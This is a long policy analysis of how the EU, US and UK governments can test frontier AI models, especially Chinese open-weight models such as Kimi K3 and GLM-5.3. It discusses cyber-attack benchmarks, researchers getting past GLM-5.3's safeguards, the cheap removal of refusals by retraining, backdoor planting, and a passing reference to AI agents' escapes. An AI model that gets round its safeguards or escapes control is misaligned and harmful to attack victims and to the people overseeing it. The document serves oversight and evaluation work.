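Neither law lets state officials test a model, but California's requires a developer to publish its assessment of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company that has never invited an outside evaluator must therefore disclose that. This may matter most for Meta and xAI, which are based in the United States and have enough revenue to be covered. The summaries of internal use are also unusual because they concern models that may never be released to the public.

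Both laws cover companies based on what they build and earn, so a foreign headquarters does not in itself exempt a company. Alibaba easily passes the revenue test, and would have to comply if one of its Qwen models crossed the computing threshold and the company did enough business in the state. A smaller Chinese laboratory could cross the computing threshold but avoid the heavier duties because its revenue is too low. The first state to sue such a laboratory would have to establish that posting weights on a website its residents use is enough to give its courts jurisdiction. American judges usually want evidence that the company deliberately sought business in the state.

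## Testing a model without its developer's permission

Officials can test a released model as any member of the public could. They can download the weights of an open model and run them on their own machines, or open an account and send questions to a closed one. CAISI published six assessments of Chinese models between September 2025 and September 2026, none of which needed the developers' consent.

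### Why a government needs no special power

A government agency needs a legal power to override a developer's refusal to give it access to a model. If the model is publicly available to download, the agency can get it without the developer's help, so it needs only funding and a remit that covers the testing.

CAISI's remit comes partly from the statute that founded NIST in 1901. That statute, which Congress has amended many times, lets NIST do research on measurement and publish standards. The rest comes from the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House told CAISI to evaluate advanced Chinese models and publish results where appropriate. Because the plan is a policy document, a later president could drop the task without asking Congress, though the statute would still allow the work.

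NIST also asks CAISI to assess how widely people adopt foreign systems, so CAISI's reports on Chinese models include market research. CAISI found, for example, that a month after release, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek-R1 had at the same point.

UK AISI has no statute of its own, but it doesn't need one to test a model without the developer's permission, because British government departments can generally do what a private person may lawfully do unless a law forbids them to.

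Authority to test a model does not guarantee that the results will be released. A former State Department official recalls in Just Security that the American centre tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders could not decide what to do with them. A government's own bans may also hinder testing. In October 2026 the administration barred civilian agencies from using DeepSeek's products, and it is unclear whether CAISI, which belongs to a civilian department, has an exception.

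### What licences and terms of service forbid

Some open-weight models have licences that place almost no restrictions on testers. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the material if they keep the copyright notice. A tester can retrain the model until it stops refusing requests, and can publish the test results.

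TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported that Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights under its own licence. The licence's condition for large companies that sell access to models should not affect a government laboratory, which does not sell access.

Meta's terms for Llama 4 pose more of a problem for testers. They forbid users to remove the model's safety measures. Individuals who live in the EU, and companies whose main place of business is there, also get no licence for models that process both images and text. A European contractor that tested Llama 4 for the AI Office could break both rules.

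It is doubtful how far a developer could hold a government to licence terms that restrict testing. Under the EU's software directive, anyone with the right to use a program may study and test how it works, and a contract cannot prohibit this. Britain has a similar rule. But courts have not settled whether a model's weights count as a program, or whether copyright protects them at all, and a user whom the licence excludes may have no right to use the model. In the United States, a copyright owner who sues the federal government can win damages but not an order to stop, so a developer could not use copyright law to halt tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

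A developer has much more control over a hosted model than over one that others can download. Terms of service commonly forbid customers to bypass safeguards, look for weaknesses in the service or use its answers to train a competing model. Some software companies, most famously the database company Oracle, have also long banned customers from publishing performance comparisons. A developer that objects to a government's tests can close the account without going to court. Testers looking for dangerous capabilities are also likely to attract attention, because they send the kind of requests that get other customers banned.

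### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, while the weights were still private.

One of the two main tests the institutes ran was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 real flaws from recent years in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The model receives a flaw and tries to build a working attack on it. It earns credit for each milestone it reaches, so a score of 32% does not mean it completed a third of the attacks.

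UK AISI built the other test, "The Last Ones", as a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Kimi K3 had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

The table gives the main results. Its ExploitBench scores, given to one decimal place, come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

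| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench tasks on which the model reached the highest severity | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the full network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models succeeded six and seven times. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it access to the network. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would usually be a harder target. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either test.

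There were few attempts. If the true chance of a highest-severity attack were 7% per task, Kimi K3 would fail all 41 tasks about one time in twenty. One success in ten network attacks is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. The average number of steps is better evidence, because every attempt counts toward it even if the model never finishes.

Scores can also change for reasons unrelated to the model. Two weeks earlier, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, three points lower than in the joint assessment. The institutes did not explain the difference. It is too small to reverse the ranking, since Kimi K3 was eight points ahead, but it is a reason not to read much into gaps of two or three points.

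CAISI also places every model on a single scale of ability, using a method from school examinations called item response theory. It assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all its results. It scales them so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a given task. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points ahead solves it about 91% of the time. Kimi K3's position is less certain than the other models' because CAISI had to estimate it from ExploitBench alone, while it had results from several kinds of cyber test for the others.

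The institutes tested the American models with their filters switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do, so the comparison depended on cooperation from American developers. Without it, the testers could have measured Kimi K3 but would have struggled to say how far it was behind the leading models.

### How the testers reached Kimi K3

It is unclear whose servers the testers used. The weights were not yet public, so the model was probably running on Moonshot's own service or that of a company Moonshot had supplied with the model. The institutes have not said whether they used an ordinary customer account or made a special arrangement. They wrote only that they had run a selection of cyber tests "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup".

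CAISI and UK AISI usually avoid developers' own services when they test open-weight models. For its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI downloaded the weights of the Chinese models from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It did not query Z.ai's, DeepSeek's or any other company's service, and it warned that those services might give different results, especially in tests of safeguards. UK AISI also avoided the developers' services when it tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

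Whoever runs a hosted model could train it on the testers' questions, which would spoil the test. Scale AI, an American company, built a 600-question chemistry test with CAISI and keeps the questions private for this reason, according to its policy head Max Fenkell in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Sending secret questions about weapons or hacking to Moonshot's servers would have given them to a Chinese company, but ExploitBench was already public.

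This can't be the whole explanation, because the network attack was UK AISI's own test and the institutes ran it anyway. Cost and speed may also have mattered. Ten attempts at up to 100 million tokens each could total a billion tokens, which is a lot to run through a new, busy service in a week.

UK AISI planned to test Kimi K3 in the same way as other open models once Moonshot released the weights. Moonshot released them, but as of 25 November UK AISI's blog, where it publishes its findings, listed no further assessment of the model. The two governments' published evidence on Kimi K3 is still preliminary and covers only hacking.

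### CAISI's other reports on Chinese models

The other five reports cover models whose weights were already public. CAISI's comparisons begin with NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, and NIST lists the later ones among the centre's publications.

| Models | Date | One result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | They trailed American models on performance, cost, security and adoption |
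| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | It solved 40% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark, against 73.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tested in April 2026 | It scored 44% on a private programming test, against 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (figures from the GLM-5.2 report) |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier |
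| GLM-5.3 | September 2026 | It was the most capable open-weight model at hacking |

The report on GLM-5.2 shows that testers can learn a lot without the developer's help. Z.ai had published no results on hacking, on safeguards or on whether outsiders could hijack the model when it acted as an agent. CAISI tested all three. The model refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step. None of the publicly known hijacking methods worked on it.

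CAISI also checked Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability falls between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. On a programming test that CAISI wrote and kept private, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%, and CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6. Z.ai's claim concerned standard public benchmarks, so both findings could be correct. The private test is a better measure of how well the model handles unfamiliar problems.

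The testers still relied on information Z.ai had chosen to publish. They used its recommended settings and found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt the company had supplied. They also reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that they were running the model correctly. A model whose weights were published without instructions would be harder to test fairly.

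### GLM-5.3 and independent checks

These assessments go out of date quickly. In July, Kimi K3 looked well behind the American models. On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

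*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks on its own. Anthropic had announced the first model able to do this, Claude Mythos Preview, five months earlier and had restricted its release. The researchers used simple methods to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and has an interest in showing that Chinese models are dangerous.

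But anyone could check the result, because GLM-5.3's weights were public. Irregular, a private security firm, found that the model completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on 30 October, which found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Such independent checks are rare for closed models because the developer decides who gets enough access to repeat a test.

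### What downloaded weights allow

A laboratory that has a model's weights can keep its test questions secret, run the model as often as its computing resources allow, and return to exactly the same version a year later. A hosted model guarantees none of this, and the developer can change it at any time.

Running these models costs little for evaluators and attackers alike. UK AISI estimated that one full attempt at its network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices, against about $85 with the Claude models used for comparison.

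Testers can also retrain the model to see how well its safeguards last. In October 2026 UK AISI studied open-weight models that work with proteins, whose developers can filter dangerous biology out of the training data. It found that the filtering was effective but might not survive further training. Testers could not have run this experiment through an ordinary customer account.

Governments have made little use of this freedom in their published work on Chinese chat models. CAISI left GLM-5.2's built-in refusals in place and described its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models it tested, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, put the cost of removing GLM-5.3's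 safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing. A criminal group could therefore afford to make a modification that the published government tests left out. The institutes may have tested modified versions in private, and they have a good reason not to publish instructions for making them.

### What public access leaves out

The limits depend partly on whether the developer has released weights or only a hosted service.

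| What a tester might want | Hosted service | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before any public release | No | No |
| A version without refusals | No, unless the developer supplies one | Yes, after further training |
| A view of the model's inner workings | No | Yes |
| Questions the developer can't see | No | Yes |
| Training data and internal test results | No | No |
| Answers to follow-up questions | Only if the developer chooses | Only if the developer chooses |

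Officials come closest to testing a model before release when its developer opens the service first and publishes the weights later. Kimi K3's weights were due 11 days after its launch, and Z.ai planned a two-week gap for GLM-5.3. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service in October 2026 and promised its weights for 4 November (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). A bad test result during such a gap could still persuade the developer to keep the weights private, but the developer has no duty to wait for the result or act on it. Z.ai used its delay to test GLM-5.3 with security partners it had chosen, and it is unclear whether any government was among them.

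Once a model's weights are public, a warning mostly helps defenders. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Companies have roughly that long to fix their systems before anyone can download the same abilities. A warning does not stop criminals from using a model they already have. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker who breached several of South Korea's largest banks in the autumn of 2026 used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

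Testers also cannot see how a developer made its model. Kimi K3 was much better at general tasks than at hacking, and The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain this. If Moonshot had trained the model on answers from Anthropic's Claude, whose filters block advanced hacking questions, the training data would have contained little about hacking. This fits the scores, but so does the simpler explanation that Moonshot put its effort into other skills. Only Moonshot's training records could show which explanation is right.

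CAISI's mandate includes looking for backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that a model shows only when it meets a secret trigger. These are harder still to rule out, because testers who don't know the trigger could ask millions of questions without finding it. Research by UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggested in 2025 that planting backdoors through training data may be easier than people had thought. Testers who have the weights can look for signs of a backdoor inside the model, but finding none would not prove that the model has no backdoor.

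The biggest limitation in testing a closed model without permission is that evaluators can't access a version without safeguards. A low score could mean that the model is harmless or only that its filters work. CAISI would face this uncertainty with any American developer that declined to supply an unfiltered version.

### If Chinese developers stop publishing weights

Governments have access to most Chinese models only because the developers have chosen to publish them, and that could change. The House Homeland Security Committee said in November 2026 that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models. Companies also have a reason to keep weights private, since they could then charge every user. Alibaba had already released Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, only as a hosted service.

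If Chinese developers closed their models but still sold access abroad, testers would permanently face the limits they faced with Kimi K3 in its first week. They could run public benchmarks, but running a private test would reveal it to the developer, so they would have to decide whether each one was worth revealing. If Beijing cut off foreign customers as well, testers would have only older models to study. They could extrapolate the trend from those, but UK AISI warns that its estimate of the gap does not predict whether future open models will match the recent jumps in American ones.

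Less openness would also reduce the danger, because developers would keep control of their models after release. But it would not protect other countries from the Chinese state's use of the models or from an accident inside a Chinese laboratory, and outsiders would be less able to judge either risk.

If a Chinese developer sold a closed model in Europe instead of releasing its weights, it would lose the open-source exemption, and the EU would gain some legal authority. Officials could then demand records that a download of the weights would not include, although the developer might need Beijing's approval to hand them over.

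## Which developers each government reaches

The European Union has legal power over almost every large AI developer, but by early December 2026 the Commission had confirmed using it on only two named companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. The United States and Britain get deeper access from fewer companies, mostly ones that have worked with government testers for years. A government's reach over a developer with weak government ties, such as Meta or Moonshot, depends on where the company does business, what agreements it has signed and whether it publishes its models' weights.

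The table below uses five levels:

- Power used: officials have used the law to demand information from the company about its AI products.
- Power on paper: the law lets officials demand information or access, but nothing public shows that they have done so.
- Agreement: the company lets government staff test its models, usually before release.
- Public models only: officials can test what the company has released, as any customer or downloader could.
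- Nothing: officials have no way to examine the model.

Officials can sometimes learn at least as much through an agreement as through a legal power. UK AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos by agreement while the AI Office, days away from gaining its powers, was still struggling to obtain the model.

The entries are current as of early December 2026. "Agreement unknown" means that public sources don't show whether the company has an agreement. The FTC could send a demand to any company with American users, so the US column mentions this power only where the agency has used it. The UK column lists no legal powers because it is unclear whether Parliament has passed the clause on inspecting foreign AI firms.

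| Developer | EU | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Power used | Power used (FTC); agreement | Agreement |
| Anthropic | Power used | Power used (FTC, export letter); agreement | Agreement |
| Google | Power on paper | Power used (FTC, on chatbots); agreement | Agreement |
| Microsoft | Power on paper | Agreement | Public models only; agreement unknown |
| xAI | Power on paper | Power used (FTC, on chatbots); agreement | Public models only; agreement unknown |
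| Meta | Power on paper | Power used (FTC, on chatbots); agreement unknown | Public models only; agreement unknown |
| Amazon | Power on paper | Public models only; agreement unknown | Public models only; agreement unknown |
| Nvidia | Power on paper | Public models only; agreement unknown | Public models only; agreement unknown |
| Mistral | Power on paper | Public models only; agreement unknown | Public models only; agreement unknown |
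| DeepSeek | Power on paper | Public models only; tested | Public models only; tested |
| Alibaba | Power on paper | Public models only | Public models only |
| Moonshot | Power on paper | Public models only; tested | Public models only; tested |
| Z.ai | Power on paper | Public models only; tested | Public models only; tested |

The EU column probably understates what the AI Office has done. The office sent requests to more than 30 companies in August, and the Commission said only that they were located across the world, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Some of the companies marked "power on paper" are likely among them.

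### What signing the EU code changes

Independent experts drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, help any model provider meet its ordinary duties. The third, on safety and security, is relevant only to developers of models with systemic risk.

By September 2026 the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. The page did not list Meta, Nvidia or any Chinese developer. A full signature alone is little evidence of a company's safety work, because the safety chapter applies only to companies with models in the systemic-risk class. Several of the 21 are small firms that may never train such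 a model.

Companies have the same legal duties whether or not they sign, but signing gives them an accepted way to show compliance, while non-signatories must show it by other means. Signatories also meet the regulator regularly through a task force that the AI Office chairs. Euronews (2025) reported that in August 2025 the Commission was saying non-signatories could expect more scrutiny. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, added that signatories could expect smaller fines.

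The safety chapter's main product for officials interested in dangerous capabilities is a report on each covered model. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memo by Matteo Pistillo of the safety evaluator Apollo Research, quotes the terms. A signatory must describe how it has used the model, including to develop or evaluate other models, and outline its plans for developing the model over the next six months. The AI Office can get much of this information from a company that hasn't signed, but it has to know what to ask for.

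Refusing to sign seems to have had few consequences so far. The Commission has announced no action against Meta, while OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies it was preparing proceedings against in December, had both signed in full. Their agents' escapes explain this difference better than their signatures do, and the Commission may have sent Meta questions in private. An American company may even gain some goodwill at home by refusing, since the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

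By the time of the August requests, the AI Office expected providers to have signed the code or to be following its three chapters another way, according to Mätzler. A company that had done neither would find the questions hard to answer. But Cornelißen reports that the requests went mainly to companies that were not yet talking to the office informally, so regular contact seems to do more than signing the code to help a company avoid formal questions.

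### Meta

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign any part of the code, which it said took Europe "down the wrong path", TechInformed reported. But in July 2026 the European Commission named Meta among the signatories of a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, which does not cover dangerous capabilities.

Meta is one of the easiest for the EU to act against among the large developers that refused the code of practice. It runs its European business from Ireland, so the Commission could deliver an order and collect a fine there. The Commission also had a possible reason to question Meta, since Borak listed its models in August, along with OpenAI's and Anthropic's, among those involved in recent hacking incidents. If a Meta model with systemic risk on the EU market had caused a serious incident, Meta would have had to report it even without signing the code. It is unclear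 whether Meta filed a report or received a request from the Commission.

In the United States, Meta was not part of the agreements that NIST announced on 5 May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By late June the Trump administration was pressing Meta to submit its models for federal review. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*, cited a *New York Times* report that described the company as the lone holdout among major American developers. Hale (2026), in *We hope to sign the agreement soon*, reported on the same day that the White House wanted to evaluate the models' abilities and vulnerabilities. The quotation in Hale's headline suggests that a deal was close.

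Forlini reported that Meta attended the 4 August White House meeting on the voluntary framework, and Nolan reported that the companies there had agreed to the framework. This is limited evidence of cooperation, because the framework lets companies submit models but does not require them to, and it is separate from an agreement with CAISI. It is unclear whether Meta has since signed an agreement or submitted a model.

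A government's legal authority over Meta matters more if Meta stops publishing its weights. Outsiders could download its Llama models, though under a licence that forbids removing their safety measures. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, cites reports from 2025 that Meta might keep a new flagship model, code-named Avocado, proprietary. If Meta's best models are closed, a government without an agreement with Meta has only the access of an ordinary customer. The White House framework would also become more relevant, because it covers closed models but not open ones.

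### xAI

xAI signed the code's safety chapter and called the rest "overreach". It therefore has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright, but it accepted the chapter that deals with weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control. Meta's refusal and xAI's partial signature look similar on a list of companies that resisted the code. They have quite different consequences for the AI Office, because xAI has promised to assess systemic risks in the way the code describes and Meta has not.

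Luong puts the training compute of xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26 operations, 50 times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, a few weeks before the EU's duties for model providers began, so it has until August 2027 to make that model comply. Later Grok models have no grace period unless they build on the same main training run.

The US government has the firmest relationship with xAI, through a May 2026 agreement that allows CAISI to test the company's models before and after release. The agreement doesn't show that CAISI has tested any version of Grok, and NIST has not said which companies' models were covered by the 40 evaluations it counted that month. UK AISI has no documented relationship with xAI.

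### Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia

Microsoft has signed the whole EU code and has an agreement with CAISI. Among the American companies here, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have more complete formal ties.

Amazon has signed the code too, but it has no publicly known agreement with CAISI. If Meta was the only holdout among major American developers in June, Amazon either had an unannounced arrangement or did not count as a major developer. Amazon examines other developers' models, and its researchers wrote the report on Fable 5 that led to the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. It is unclear whether any government has examined Amazon's own models in the same way before release.

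Nvidia makes the chips that most of the industry uses to train its models, and it also publishes some models, such as the Cosmos video models. It has not signed the EU code and has no announced agreement with CAISI, but it attended the August meeting at the White House. The framework covers closed models, so Nvidia would have little to submit as long as it mainly publishes weights, which officials can download.

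### Mistral

Mistral is the simplest company in the table for the AI Office to regulate. Its headquarters are in Paris, so it needs no authorised representative, and French courts would enforce a fine. It has also signed the whole code. The Commission has announced no formal request to the company.

The EU's authority over Mistral still depends on the model. Mistral must keep technical documentation for the AI Office on a closed model that it sells, but not on a freely licensed open-weight model below the systemic-risk class. Mistral signed the safety chapter, but so did much smaller companies, so its signature doesn't show whether it has a model in that class.

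It is unclear whether Mistral has given French or British government testers a model before release, and nothing in Britain requires it to. CAISI's agreements so far are with American developers, and its work on foreign models concentrates on adversaries. France is a US ally, so CAISI has no instruction to examine Mistral as it examines DeepSeek. American and British officials could download Mistral's open models, but they have less reason to test them than Chinese models, which are stronger and worry their governments more.

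### The Chinese developers

All four Chinese developers have the same public record with foreign governments' AI testers and regulators. The table separates that record from reasonable inferences.

| Question | What is documented | What can be inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Does it have a representative in the EU under the AI Act? | Nobody has publicly named one for DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai | Alibaba, and perhaps Moonshot, probably needs one |
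| Has it signed the EU code of practice? | No | It may fear trouble in China, and refusing has cost little |
| Has it answered a request under the AI Act? | Not known; some recipients are in Asia | One or more probably received questions on copyright |
| Does it have an agreement with a foreign testing institute? | None announced | A secret agreement is possible but unlikely |

The absence of a publicly named representative is weak evidence that a company has not appointed one. Under Article 54, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a representative must show its contract to the AI Office on request, but the Article does not require the company to announce the appointment. The office could therefore know of representatives that the public doesn't. DeepSeek's earlier conduct suggests that it may not have appointed one, since the Italian data protection authority found in January 2025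 that it lacked the separate representative that data protection law requires.

The Commission's description of the recipients of the August requests fits Chinese developers well, because they have not signed the code and nothing suggests they were talking to the AI Office informally. Nobody has confirmed that any recipient was Chinese, though.

How much the office could ask of each company depends on its models, and Alibaba probably has the heaviest duties. Luong gives Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, an estimated training compute of 1.5 × 10^25 operations, half as much again as the EU's threshold. The other figures in Luong's paper allow a rough check. Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max on 36 trillion tokens, and the model has about 1 trillion parameters. An earlier Qwen flagship used 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token. If Qwen3-Max used the same share, it would have about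 94 billion active parameters, and the Commission's formula gives:

6 × (94 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 2.0 × 10^25

Both figures are above the threshold. The model would fall below it only if the true figure were at least a third lower than Luong's estimate. Alibaba released Qwen3-Max in September 2025, after the duties began, and only as a hosted service, so neither the grace period nor the open-source exemption applies. If Alibaba supplies the model to EU customers, it should have notified the Commission, appointed a representative and tested the model for systemic risks. It is unclear whether it has done any of these.

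Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a closer case. The Next Web gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot's previous generation, Kimi K2, used 32 billion of its 1 trillion parameters for each token. At the same share, K3 would use about 90 billion and would cross the threshold after about 19 trillion training tokens. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, and Alibaba used 36 trillion for Qwen3-Max. K3 probably belongs in the class if Moonshot trained it on an amount of text comparable to Alibaba's.

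Moonshot may have extra duties even if K3 is below the threshold. K3's licence requires a separate agreement from companies that earn a lot from selling access to the model, and the Commission could easily treat this requirement like the user limits that stop a licence from counting as open source. Moonshot would then have to keep technical documentation for the AI Office and appoint a representative.

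Z.ai probably has the fewest obligations under EU law, because it published GLM-5.3 under the permissive MIT licence. Unless the model is in the systemic-risk class, Z.ai does not have to appoint a representative or prepare technical documentation for officials. But CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The Commission could impose both requirements by placing the model in the class itself, perhaps after an alert from its scientific panel.

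DeepSeek's V3 seems to be under the EU AI Act's systemic-risk threshold, and the company has until August 2027 to make the model comply with the Act. Its newer models have no such extension, but public information doesn't establish whether any of them belongs in the systemic-risk class.

American and British testers have covered some of these companies more than others. CAISI published six assessments of Chinese models between September 2025 and September 2026. They dealt with DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, and none focused on an Alibaba model. Yet Alibaba's Qwen models had the largest following on Hugging Face in March 2026, with more than 100,000 modified versions, according to Luong. Testers could download most Qwen models, but they could use Qwen3-Max only through Alibaba's own service, where Alibaba could see their questions.

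None of the companies was among the roughly 190 organisations that had signed the EU's labelling code by early August 2026, though signing would have been an easy way to build ties with the EU. The only Chinese signatory named in the commentary on 虎嗅网 was Lenovo, the computer maker. According to the commentary, a developer that signs EU codes to win European customers might prompt Beijing to restrict the export of its weights, while one that stays out has higher compliance costs in Europe and no say in how officials write the rules.

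This explains reluctance better than it explains not signing a code on labelling, which doesn't require a company to send weights anywhere. Commercial indifference may matter as much. The same commentary reports that Floxy, an Estonian company, cut its costs by about 92% when it moved to DeepSeek-V3, so European demand for Chinese models is growing without the developers having to sign anything. If a company like Floxy runs the downloaded weights itself, DeepSeek earns nothing from it and has no European revenue to protect.

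Alibaba has more reason to cooperate than the other three. It sells to European shoppers through AliExpress and has shares listed in New York, so European and American authorities could hurt parts of its business unrelated to Qwen. If the Commission wanted to establish that the Act binds Chinese developers, it would be more likely to get an answer from Alibaba than from DeepSeek.

### Models kept for internal use

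Every power in the table is weaker when a company uses a model only internally. Companies normally do this for a while before release, and they may decide never to release a model. Pistillo notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public. Researchers worry most about models that help to design, train or test their successors, since a laboratory's strongest model is often one that outsiders haven't seen.

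The Hugging Face breach made this a practical problem. OpenAI's technical report on the incident found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role, according to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026). Andrš argues that companies can't assume the AI Act doesn't cover a model just because they never released it. The *New York Times* concluded that the breach fell into a murky area for enforcement, according to a summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

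Pistillo sets out the fullest argument that the Act covers internal use. It has several steps:

- The Act applies to an AI system that a company "puts into service", and the definition includes a system that the company supplies for its own use in the EU.
- The Act does not use that phrase for general-purpose models, which it covers only once the provider places them on the market.
- Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, connects the two. If a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as being on the market.
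- A company can hardly use a model for serious work without giving it tools, permissions and software, and this makes it part of a system.

On this reading, the Act covers most powerful models from the day a company's staff start working with them. Pistillo adds that on the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover a company's weaker internal tools but not its strongest models.

A developer could reply that Recital 97 also says the duties do not apply to a model used for purely internal processes, provided these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The developer could also argue that a recital can help judges interpret an article but can't override it, and that the articles say only that a model must be placed on the market. Pistillo uses the same rule to discount a different recital. Finally, the legislators may simply have accepted the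 odd result because they wanted lighter rules for models than for finished systems.

The Act also exempts AI that a company develops and uses for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". A laboratory might claim this exemption for a model that only helps its researchers. Pistillo argues that the Act distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product, so designing the next commercial chatbot would not qualify. This argument is persuasive for OpenAI or Alibaba, which sell what they build, but less so for a laboratory that publishes its findings and has no product.

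Even if Pistillo is right, the argument applies to some companies much more easily than others because it concerns use in the EU. Use by Mistral's engineers in Paris would plainly count. Meta has staff in Ireland, so an internal model that they could use might count too. DeepSeek says it has no offices outside China, so the argument would not normally cover a model that only its own staff used. The Act also covers foreign companies when people in the EU use an AI system's output, but DeepSeek would have to send that output to Europe first.

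The code of practice gives the AI Office some information about internal use but does not settle the legal question. It treats the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and its model reports cover the use of a model to build others. This applies to xAI as well as to the companies that signed in full. Meta has made no such promise to the EU, but California law explicitly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own frontier models. On internal use, California's law is therefore clearer than the EU's.

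Agreements with developers are the only documented way governments have tested unreleased models. CAISI has evaluated some that remained unreleased, but developers choose which models to submit. It is unclear whether the companies that gave UK AISI early access offered any model they did not intend to sell.

If Moonshot or DeepSeek trained a powerful model and used it only internally, none of the three governments could download it, buy access to it or enforce an order to see it. They would have to learn of it from their intelligence services, the company's announcements, or an accident that affected computers outside the company.
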